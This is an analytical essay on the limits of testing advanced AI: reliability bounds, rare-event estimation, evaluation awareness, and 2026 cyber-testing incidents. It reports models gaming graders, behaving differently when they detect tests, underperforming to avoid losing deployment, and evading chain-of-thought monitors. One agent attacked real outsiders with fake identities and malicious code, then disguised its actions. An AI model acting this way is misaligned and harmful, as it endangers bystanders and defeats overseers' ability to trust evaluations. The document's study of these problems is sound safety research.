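Engineers can sometimes justify a stronger claim by adding a second system. The Sizewell B nuclear plant in England has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary one runs about 100,000 lines of software and was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary one is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

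If two ordinary programs each fail once in 1,000 demands, they will probably fail together more often than once in a million, the rate expected if their failures were independent. Some demands are harder than others, and a demand that causes one program to fail is more likely to cause the other to fail. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

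Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying is legitimate. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the chance that the complex channel, A, fails on a given demand. Let *p*<sub>B</sub> be the chance that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The reactor is in danger only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails every time A does. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, so it has no bearing on whether A fails on this particular demand. Therefore

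$$P(\text{both channels fail on a demand}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

Testing can provide the figure for A, and proof and careful analysis the figure for B. Littlewood and Rushby then add a term *C* for mistakes that could defeat both channels at once, such as an error in the safety requirements that they share. They consider 10<sup>−5</sup> a plausible and conservative value for *C*, and combine it with one in 1,000 for A and one in 100 for B:

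$$10^{-5} + 10^{-3}\times 10^{-2} = 2\times 10^{-5}$$

This is a failure on about one demand in 50,000. Littlewood and Rushby think that random tests can credibly support claims of failure rates down to about one in 10,000, so the second channel improves on what tests alone could show. Improving each channel to one in 10,000 would bring the product down to one in 100 million, but *C* would keep the total near one in 100,000.

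One example of a shared mistake comes from aviation. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the pumps had lost the ability to send commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft was programmed to ignore its warning unless both pump computers had failed. The designers had misjudged how to tell whether a pump computer was working properly, and that mistake disabled both the pumps and the alarm.

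The multiplication does not work for a single AI model that has both a proof and a test record. Suppose its developers put the chance that the proof is flawed at one in 100, and the chance that the model fails on any given use, all doubts considered, at one in 1,000. Multiplying these to get one in 100,000 would count the doubt about the proof twice. If a sound proof rules out failure, the model can fail only when the proof is flawed, so the one in 1,000 already includes that doubt. The chance of failure given a flawed proof is then one in ten, which multiplied by one in 100 gives one in 1,000 again. Developers have to combine the evidence by Bayes' rule instead, which gives the smaller improvements in the table above.

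A proved permission checker that stands between an AI model and other computers is a better fit. The model is the complex channel, and harm requires both a forbidden attempt by the model and a flaw in the checker. The bound assumes that an imperfect checker stops nothing, so it holds even if every forbidden attempt exploits the flaw. But it does not cover a model that makes more forbidden attempts once it has found a flaw, since *p*<sub>A</sub> would then depend on whether the checker is imperfect. The term *C* would also have to include every way round the checker, such as persuading an employee to do what the model can't.

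Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, also restrict the bound to systems whose second channel, the checker, is simple enough that it might be perfect. The bound therefore does not apply when the checker is a second large AI model that judges whether the first one's answers are ethical.

### When the tests don't resemble the use

AI models are easier to test in bulk than aircraft software, because a company can run thousands of copies at once, but they also get far more use. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At 2.5 billion messages, a failure rate of one in a million means 2,500 failures a day, and the 0.1% bound from 3,000 clean tests allows up to 2.5 million.

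To show with 95% confidence that such a system fails no more than once a day, its developer would need about 7.5 billion clean tests, or three days' worth of messages. A large company might manage to run that many, but no group of people could read 7.5 billion replies, so a program would have to mark them. If the program missed half of all failures, the developer would need twice as many tests. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, people would have 750,000 false alarms to check. Littlewood and Strigini argued similarly in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so confidence was now limited by how far anyone could trust the test set-up and the method of judging the results.

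The rule of three also requires independent tests. If a tester writes 100 questions and rewords each 30 times, the 3,000 tests may provide little more evidence than 100 would, because a model that handles one version safely will probably handle the others safely too. Asking exactly the same question 3,000 times gives a bound for that question only.

The requirement that tests resemble real use is harder to meet. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability always depends on its setting, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. People find new uses for an AI model after its release, so even a perfect sample of last year's messages may not represent next year's. Developers also replace their models often, and each new version needs its own tests for the same reason that a repaired program needs another clean run. The tests may not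 represent real use at all if a model can recognise them and then behaves differently.

Users who want the system to fail are a bigger problem. They don't choose their inputs at random, so a failure rate measured on ordinary messages is a poor guide to how often a determined attacker will succeed. Ordinary users might never have produced a file like the 156-byte ZIP that could corrupt the memory of Lean programs, for example, but anyone who had it could trigger the fault every time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards, can make catastrophic failures much more common than they are in ordinary use.

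Running many copies of an AI model adds to the danger because every copy has the same faults. As Butler and Finelli point out, software does not wear out, and its faults are there from the start. Machine parts wear out at different times, so most still work when one breaks, but a prompt that defeats one copy of a model will probably defeat them all. The average failure rate may be no higher than for a single copy, but millions of failures could happen on the same day. However, the developer has only one model to repair.

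### Estimating failures too rare to see

The rule of three treats every test as a pass or a fail, which discards information. A language model's output is partly random, so a prompt that gets a safe reply once has some chance of getting a dangerous one if it is repeated. Researchers have started to measure that chance directly and to use near misses to predict failures they have not yet seen.

Liu and colleagues estimate the chance of a harmful reply to a single prompt. They note that measuring the chance of a one-in-100,000 reply by repeating the prompt may take about a million attempts, nearly all of them uninformative. Their method starts many replies at once and pauses them at intervals. It groups the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to lead to the harmful outcome, drops some of the unpromising ones, and makes extra copies of the promising ones. To avoid overcounting the copies,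 the method gives each reply a weight, which is divided among its copies. If a reply with a weight of 1/100 becomes five copies, each gets 1/500. The estimate is the total weight of the harmful replies.

Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average even when the method guesses badly about which replies are promising, though bad guesses make it less efficient. But the estimate can still be zero in most runs, so a single result of zero does not prove safety. The method also relies on another model to score the finished replies, and the result holds only for the prompt chosen for testing.

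*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* estimates the chances of even rarer events, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It breaks each event into a chain of more likely steps. If an outcome requires passing nine thresholds, and a tenth of the cases that reach each threshold pass it, the chance of passing all nine is one in a billion, though no single step is hard to measure. So far the method predicts only whether a model's most likely next word, or part of a word, is a particular one.

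Developers also need to know how dangerous the worst prompt will be among the millions that users send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, tried to forecast this from a small sample. For each prompt in the sample, they measured the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. They then looked at how that chance grows among the most dangerous prompts as the sample gets larger. If *p<sub>n</sub>* is the level that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, they expect roughly

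$$-\ln p_n = c\,n^{-k}$$

where *c* and *k* are constants that they fit to the ten most dangerous prompts in the sample. In an invented example, the worst prompt in 100 might succeed once in 100 million attempts, and the worst in 1,000 once in 10,000 attempts. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4, so the formula predicts that it will halve again with each tenfold increase. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then succeed once in 100 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 once in ten. A developer who had seen only 1,000 prompts, none of them alarming, would have good reason to worry about a larger release.

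Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, forecasts for the single worst prompt were that close 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it gives developers false confidence. A simpler statistical method was too low 72% of the time.

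They also forecast how often different instructions from a developer would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions. These forecasts were fairly accurate too, but the model only answered multiple-choice questions, and it might act differently on an open-ended task.

These results are much better than the rule of three would allow, but they depend on two further assumptions: that the test prompts come from the same source as the real ones, which excludes attackers who adapt to the model, and that the formula holds well beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked it only up to about a thousandfold increase, because checking it at the scale of a real release would take millions or billions of prompts. Going from 1,000 test prompts to one day of ChatGPT's messages is a 2.5-million-fold increase.

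Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue over that range. Butler and Finelli would probably have objected, since they saw little reason to believe that a statistical model accurate for moderately rare failures is also accurate for extremely rare ones. Developers can settle part of this disagreement by comparing the forecasts with what users encounter after release, but for a catastrophic failure that check would come too late.

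## What can tests show if the system knows it is being tested?

The calculations so far assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. A system with test awareness, the ability to tell that people are testing it, might behave differently. Hibbard considered this possibility and thought careful design could remove the system's motive to deceive its testers.

### An agent with goals inside the simulation

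Hibbard would test a proposed AI by running it in a simulated world modelled on the real one and examining the future it brings about. The AI may work out that it is in a simulation and that people will inspect the results. If its goals concerned the real world, it might then act in the simulation to influence those people. Hibbard therefore requires its goals to refer only to the simulated world. An AI that wants only to make simulated people healthy gains nothing from release, so it has no reason to behave well in order to be let out. Hibbard compares it to a human, who can know all about a simulated world without wanting to escape into it.

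The AI might still try to bribe the testers by offering to work for them in the real world if they change the simulation in its favour. Hibbard proposes letting every simulation finish before anyone looks at it. By then the testers can't change it, and an AI that understands its situation well enough to think of a bribe will probably understand this too.

The argument works if designers can write down the AI's goals and the AI pursues exactly those goals. In Hibbard's mathematics, the first part is easy because designers can define the utility function over simulated histories instead of real ones. Developers can't do this with today's leading AI models. They adjust a network's numbers until it predicts human text well, then adjust them further while it practises tasks and a grader scores the results. They may publish a description of the behaviour they want, but nobody writes the finished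 model's goals. The training text also describes the real world, including much about how companies build and test AI. A developer can put such a model in a simulated office, but can't limit its goals to that office.

Even if designers could follow Hibbard's plan exactly, the AI that people released would not be quite the one they had tested. An AI needs goals about the real world to be useful there, so somebody must change its goals after the test.

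A system can also behave differently in tests without any motive to deceive. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, repeats a story about the researcher Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever an organism mutated, Ofria measured its copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. The rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria had given the organisms the same inputs in every test, and they had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying. Organisms that copied faster only outside the test environment had therefore escaped deletion. Training an AI model to pass safety tests could in principle have the same effect.

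### From a weak system to a powerful one

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues that the tests AI companies run before deployment fundamentally don't work. These tests measure dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping to make weapons, and the results are supposed to determine what a company may release. One of Häggström's three reasons for rejecting the tests, familiar from Dijkstra, is that no finite number of them can cover every situation a model will meet.

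Another reason is that the tests are informative only if the model lacks either the ability or the inclination to deceive its testers. But that is one of the things the testers need to find out, so Häggström calls the procedure "largely circular, and therefore, strictly speaking, useless". His remaining reason is that the testers have to use the model before anyone has tested it, so a model that is dangerously good at manipulating people could manipulate them. He grants that no deployed model had caused a society-wide disaster when he wrote, but thinks this is mostly because the models weren't yet capable enough to seriously challenge the tests.

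Calling these tests useless is too strong, because a model that tries to deceive its testers but sometimes slips can still fail. But Häggström is right that a good result can't itself show that the model wasn't deceiving its testers.

Korzekwa, who wrote for the research group AI Impacts, makes a similar argument about regulation, which is that watching an AI during development is not a reliable guide to what it will do afterwards. Many proposals treat AI like a car that is tested once it is built, then either sold or sent back for more work. In one experiment, developers trained a simulated robot to grasp an object by having people judge its attempts on video. It learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping. The judges approved, and watching more videos would not have changed their minds.

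Yudkowsky and Soares have a more basic objection, which doesn't depend on the AI deceiving anybody. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they imagine people who are thinking of making their colleague Bob dictator of their country. To see whether he abuses his power, they first make him mock dictator of a town. The townspeople are watching Bob and can beat him up or deny him the job, so if he behaves well, his colleagues learn little about what he would do with a real army. Similarly, an AI that people can safely test doesn't have a realistic option of killing everyone, while the AI they most need to know about does.

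Bob may sincerely expect to rule well and discover otherwise once he has the army. An AI with no plan to deceive anyone could likewise pass every test and then act differently when it has new options, which makes this objection harder to answer than a worry about lying.

Testers could try to convince a weaker AI that it has a chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI fooled by this is different from one that can recognise a real chance. Testers could instead study what happens inside the AI and predict how it would act. But the prediction would rest on a theory of how the AI thinks and how its thinking changes as it becomes more capable, and nobody could test that theory on an AI with a real chance to seize power until it was too late. Yudkowsky and Soares point to Newton's mechanics, which passed an enormous number of tests and still gives wrong answers at speeds near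 that of light. Before Einstein, the only warnings were small anomalies, such as a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

The objection is strongest when one failure would be final. If a system could do great harm but couldn't overpower everyone, developers can widen its access and powers in small steps and watch how it behaves after each. Good behaviour at one step is reasonable evidence about the next. But developers can't use this method for a step where failure would leave no one able to correct it.

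Proofs don't fully avoid this problem either. Yudkowsky and Soares note that space probe engineers sometimes succeed even though they can't test in the conditions that matter, because they have robust tools and strong theories. That is a reason to understand a system well, which a proof requires. But a proof about what an AI will do to the world depends on a model of the world, and people can check that model only against the world as it was before the AI became powerful.

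### How often models notice

Researchers usually measure test awareness by counting how often a model mentions a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research dates the problem to 2025 in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025). That year, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 spontaneously mentioned a test in 1% or 2% of cases.

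A model can become much more likely during training to write that it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different points in a stage of training that was meant to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. They tested these versions for dishonest and otherwise unwanted behaviour. The share of samples in which the model wrote that it seemed to be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no tests of this kind. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

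They also looked for what they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how somebody might grade or monitor its work, whether or not it thinks it is in a test. For example, a model given an impossible programming task considered whether hidden tests would catch its trick for getting round the requirements. Metagaming is common in tests but rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies and about 0.01% of sampled conversations from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its programming agent. On the impossible programming task, the rate was 62.1% at the end of the ability training and 58.3% in the released model.

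A low rate of metagaming may mean only that the model has stopped mentioning tests. In one test, o3 had to record measurements above a permitted limit and could avoid a penalty by falsifying them. Between the end of ability training and the model's release, metagaming in this test fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and bad behaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether safety training had taught the model to act well for good reasons or not to write down its reasoning about the test.

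The same doubt applies to later models. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found stated test awareness in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model could be aware of being tested less often, or it could be aware without saying so. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its newer GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at getting past software that monitors its chain of thought (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Neo Research also found test awareness in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

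These percentages come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend, but they show that developers can no longer assume a leading model will mistake a test for real work.

### What models do when they notice

Noticing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Hobbhahn reports that a model misbehaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, and less often when they added awareness. Testing the model while it was aware would therefore have made it look safer than it was.

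In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes an informal experiment on two of Anthropic's models that found the same effect in only one of them. The experiment used a honeypot, a test that gives a model a tempting chance to cheat. When peralice added a line at the start of the instructions telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark that measures behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of attempts to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. In a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated only about 10% of the time, and the next best model about three times as often. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task with a flaw in the scoring, it exploited the flaw. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it shows how a good score on honeypots can mislead.

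Tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent meets an obstacle, such as a warning or restriction, and has to decide what to do. All six models behaved less safely in the tests than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

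Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Stating that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but stating its purpose made a large one. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, a commentary on the OpenAI research, gives the figures for GPT-6.1 Sol. The model succeeded 92% of the time when the researchers correctly told it that the test checked whether it respects warnings, but only 18% of the time when they told it that the same test checked whether it resists prompt injection. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. A model that expects one may well mistake a genuine warning for one and ignore it.

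The two experiments conflict less than they appear to, because in both the model's behaviour seems to depend on what it infers its testers want. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour announced a test and also said that the test measured behaviour, which is a strong hint about the test's purpose. A developer who knows only the score can't tell whether the model inferred correctly, which can make it look safer than it is, or incorrectly, which can make it look more dangerous.

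o3 has shown signs of the kind of motive that Hibbard's design is supposed to exclude. Schoen and Nitishinskaya used a question-and-answer test in which the model learned that scoring above some threshold would block its deployment. In a second version, scoring *below* the threshold would block it. During the ability training, the model's reasoning about the evaluation increased only in the first version, where doing badly on purpose would keep it in use. In the released model, unwanted behaviour on this test had risen from 1.7% to 10.8%, and it appeared to be at least partly motivated by what would happen to the model afterwards. Nobody had given o3 a goal concerning its own deployment, so the motive seems to have been a by-product of training.

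### How much a pass is worth

Test awareness can be added to the earlier example, in which 3,000 clean tests cut the chance of a dangerous fault from 10% to 0.55%. As before, let *d* be the chance of the fault before testing, 10%, and *q* the share of uses on which a faulty system fails, one in 1,000. Suppose that a faulty system also recognises a fraction *r* of the tests and behaves well in all of those. It then fails a test only if it doesn't recognise it and the fault also happens to show, which has a chance of *q*(1 − *r*). Bayes' rule gives

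$$P(\text{fault}\mid n\text{ clean tests}) = \frac{d\,\bigl(1-q(1-r)\bigr)^n}{d\,\bigl(1-q(1-r)\bigr)^n + (1-d)}$$

If *r* is 99%, a faulty system's chance of failing any one test drops from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. It then passes all 3,000 tests about 97% of the time, so a clean result lowers the chance of the fault only from 10% to about 9.7%.

| Share of tests that a faulty system recognises | Chance of the fault after 3,000 clean tests |
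|---|---|
| None | 0.55% |
| 50% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 7.6% |
| 99% | 9.7% |
| All | 10% |

A tester could make up for a recognition rate of 99% by running 100 times as many tests, 300,000 in all, but only if the system has a separate chance of spotting each test. If all the tests share some feature that gives them away, the system will probably spot all of them or none. If the chance that it spots them all is 99%, the chance that it has the fault stays at about 9.9% however many tests the tester runs. The tester would learn more from a smaller number of tests built in a different way.

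Nobody knows the true value of *r* for any leading model. The measured rates miss awareness that a model doesn't mention, but they include cases in which it noticed the test and misbehaved anyway. If a faulty system recognised 43% of tests, the rate Apollo Research reported for GPT-5.5, and behaved well in all of them, 3,000 clean tests would still reduce the chance of the fault to about 2%. So passing tests may be useful evidence about some current models, though that evidence weakens quickly as recognition approaches 100%.

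### Evidence that awareness does not spoil

A failed test is much harder to explain away than a passed one. In the example, a single genuine failure proves that the fault is there, whatever the value of *r*. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found such a failure when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. It wanted to measure how long a software task the model could complete, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measurement depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating, so the test was a poor guide to ability, but it did reveal the cheating. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, which makes this unflattering result more believable.

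Real failures are harder to interpret than the one in the example. The six OpenAI models behaved worse in tests than in use, so a test failure may show that a model *can* behave badly without showing how often it will. Such a failure is still enough reason to investigate before deployment.

Developers can also make tests harder to distinguish from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI removes identifying details from past conversations, keeps the opening part of each, and has the new model continue from there. According to OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, the realistic setting seems to reduce test awareness significantly. To check the method, OpenAI recorded in advance how often it expected GPT-5.4 Thinking to show each of 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour after release.

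This method can find only behaviour that is reasonably common in ordinary conversations, and few of those conversations give a model a chance to cause a catastrophe. A reader of OpenAI's announcement on the forum LessWrong asked whether the situations in which models mention tests overlap with those that matter most for safety. If they do, the simulation will be least realistic in those important situations. The simulation must also keep getting more realistic, because newer models notice more. In December 2026, OpenAI said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore lists not only fixed tests but also monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

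Inspecting a model's internal workings could provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the model says. In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared the goal to a very precise MRI scan of an AI model, and was willing to bet on reaching it within five to ten years. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that penalising a model during training for what such inspections find may just make it better at avoiding detection. Developers can avoid this by using inspection only to measure, but they then need another way to fix the problems it reveals.

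In September 2026, Amodei wrote that more intelligent models are better able to deceive tests and "may appear aligned while having serious problems that go undetected". He wanted a broader range of tests, cross-checked by inspecting model internals, and thought "a lot of progress could be made on this in 1-2 years". Keith Klain, who works in software testing, quotes and objects to this passage in *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2026). He argues that if models can deceive tests, then developers have enough clever tests but no way to know whether those tests expose the behaviour that matters. He considers the one-to-two-year estimate detached from what testers already know.

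Klain is right about adding more tests of the same kind, as the calculation with a shared giveaway shows. But Amodei also proposes comparing the tests with a different kind of evidence, which a tester in that position needs. His estimate is only a judgement by the head of a company that builds these models, and "a lot of progress" could still leave the problem unsolved for a system much more capable than today's.

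### Whether the duty to test survives

The objection shows that passing a test doesn't establish safety, at least for a system that can recognise tests or will later have much greater power, but there is still a duty to test. Hibbard's argument depends on tests revealing some of the faults that remain after a proof, which they can do even if they miss others. Many dangerous faults aren't deliberately concealed. SEIKOURI describes an OpenAI agent that turned off security alerts because it thought an instruction not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, covered the alerts too. A model that makes this kind of mistake isn't trying to hide it, so a test can reveal it.

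The duty to test would be harder to defend if testing made people less careful. Suppose a company would keep a powerful AI locked away without any tests, but releases it after it passes 3,000 of them. If the AI recognised nearly all of them as tests, the company has released it on almost no new evidence, and the public would have been safer if nobody had run them. The company's mistake is in how it used the result, and it could avoid this by deciding beforehand that a failure will stop the release but a pass alone won't permit it.

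Test awareness also makes proof more valuable for advanced AI than for ordinary software. A correct proof that an agent can't open a payroll database holds however the agent behaves. Developers can test the proof's assumptions by attacking the permission checker, a small program they wrote and can read, so they don't have to rely on the agent behaving as it would outside a test.

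## Can testing itself do harm, and what makes it permissible?

A test can harm outsiders if the system being tested can reach them. Hibbard therefore wanted to test an AI without connecting it to the world at all. The organisations that test today's leading models have isolated them less strictly, and in 2026 several of their tests led to attacks on uninvolved people and companies.

### A world built for testing

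Hibbard's plan begins with an agent that only learns. It watches people, their conversations and the physical things around them, then reports a model of the world in the form of a program. Out of all the programs *q* that it could report, it picks

$$q^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{q}\; P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here *h* is the history the agent has observed, *P*(*h* | *q*) is the chance that program *q* would produce that history, and ρ(*q*) is how probable *q* seemed beforehand.

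To learn how people respond to what an AI does, the learning agent has to see an AI act. But an agent that knew people in great detail and could also influence them would be dangerous, so the learning agent may not act itself. Instead, it observes many separate AI systems of about human level as they talk with people.

The candidate AI then runs inside the finished model. At each step its policy π picks an action *a* on the basis of the history so far, and the model returns an observation *o* with a certain probability:

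$$a = \pi(h), \qquad o \;\text{with probability}\; \rho'(o \mid ha)$$

The people the AI meets are only predictions of how real people behave, so it can ruin their world without hurting anyone outside.

The run ends on a date fixed in advance, and nobody may look before then. As described earlier, this rule guards against an AI that tries to bribe its testers.

People explore the recorded futures only afterwards. Hibbard had worked on Vis5D, software that lets scientists explore weather simulations, and imagined combining it with features of Google Earth. A tester could zoom in on a city, move forward in time and switch layers of information on and off. Because chance affects each run, the testers would run the same AI many times and compare the results, much as weather forecasters do. The software could also calculate statistics about people's future wealth, health and intelligence. The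 recordings would show what kind of world the AI aims for, though they would not be accurate predictions.

The plan is weakest at its first step, which requires the systems that talk with people to be safe already. Hibbard assumes they are. But these systems are themselves advanced AI, so somebody ought to test them first, and the simulated world for doing so doesn't exist yet.

Information can also leak between the simulation and the real world. Hibbard reports that the philosopher David Chalmers concluded in 2010 that it will inevitably flow in both directions. The plan controls when this happens but can't prevent it. Information flows in because the simulation's model of the world comes from real observations, which may include the fact that people test AI in simulations. It flows out because testers watch the recordings. An AI whose goals end with the run has no reason to hide a message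 in the recordings, but developers can't limit current models' goals this way. A model with goals in the real world could leave a persuasive message and benefit after the run.

Testers still have the AI when the run is over, and may be tempted to use it for their own ends even if nobody persuades them to. Hibbard quotes a 2005 comment that the human factor is perhaps the weakest link in the safety of American nuclear weapons. He wanted the people who develop and test AI to make awareness of this temptation a prominent part of their working culture.

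### Tests that reached strangers

In a typical cybersecurity test, an AI agent has to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. Testers often switch off the filters that block misuse to learn what the model could do for a skilled attacker. The agent is supposed to attack only the simulated network.

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, distinguishes three ways AI tests went wrong in 2026. OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. Mistakes left earlier tests of Anthropic's and Meta's models connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had connected its agents to the internet on purpose.

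Anthropic found four incidents in its own tests, all in exercises that the same outside partner had built. The instructions wrongly stated that the models had no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the public collection from which most Python programmers install their tools. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into strangers' accounts but stopped when it worked out that they were real. When Anthropic reran that model from points in the recorded test, it usually carried on, so it may have been luck that it stopped the first time. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after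 failing to find a way to abandon its task.

UK AISI's case involved more deception. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers had given agents internet access to download tools. Between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol two. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

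The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but judged that the margin had sometimes been narrow and had depended on human vigilance. In some runs, faulty instructions had made the task look impossible by permitted means, but this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders, because that had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well.

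*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reports UK AISI's replays of the worst run. The researchers restarted the model just before it submitted the malicious code and used a simulator to supply every response, so nothing reached the internet. They also edited the model's notes on its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

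During the original run, Mythos 5 had written that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for this belief. In one, Mythos 5 treated dates in 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although Anthropic had released it in June 2026. The bad arguments all supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. The researchers therefore think it engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning", probably because its training favoured finishing tasks. They had little information about that training, so this explanation is tentative.

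Anthropic eventually reached a similar view of its own incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic was judging its own product and UK AISI was judging its own test, which is a more ordinary conflict of interest than the one that worried Hibbard. Both have asked METR for an independent review.

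These cases also complicate Hibbard's main safeguard, which was to give the AI goals only in a simulated world, expecting that it would then leave the real one alone. An AI that mistakes real people for simulated ones, or convinces itself that they are simulated because that is convenient, may see no reason to spare them. Goals confined to a simulation therefore protect people only if the AI has no connection to anything outside it. Hibbard's plan meets this condition because the AI's actions affect only the simulation.

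### Conditions for a risky test

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel offers a way to judge such tests. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society and derives conditions for it from the principles of medical research on human subjects, which are to avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and treat them justly. Experimenters should go ahead only if they have no other reasonable way to get the knowledge. They should contain the risks as far as they reasonably can, scale up deliberately, and be able and willing to stop. They should also inform the people affected, obtain approval from a democratically legitimate body, and distribute dangers and benefits fairly.

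UK AISI could probably have contained its test better, since it already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. It now requires staff to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) adopts the stricter principle that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Anthropic had intended to isolate its tests, and it believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the isolation had worked.

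The scaling condition explains how a sensible organisation came to take this risk. UK AISI had judged open internet access acceptable with earlier, weaker models, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. The same set-up with a more capable agent was a different experiment. A tester who scaled up deliberately would give each new model narrow access at first and widen it only after seeing how the model behaved.

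Testers can stop a test that goes wrong only if they notice the problem. UK AISI ended every run within an hour of its first alert, but the misconduct had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August. Martin considers this the common failure in all these cases. "You just don't test without monitoring," he told Scientific American. Hobbhahn, of Apollo Research, defends UK AISI's experiment as "good science and reasonable practice", but agrees that it should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start.

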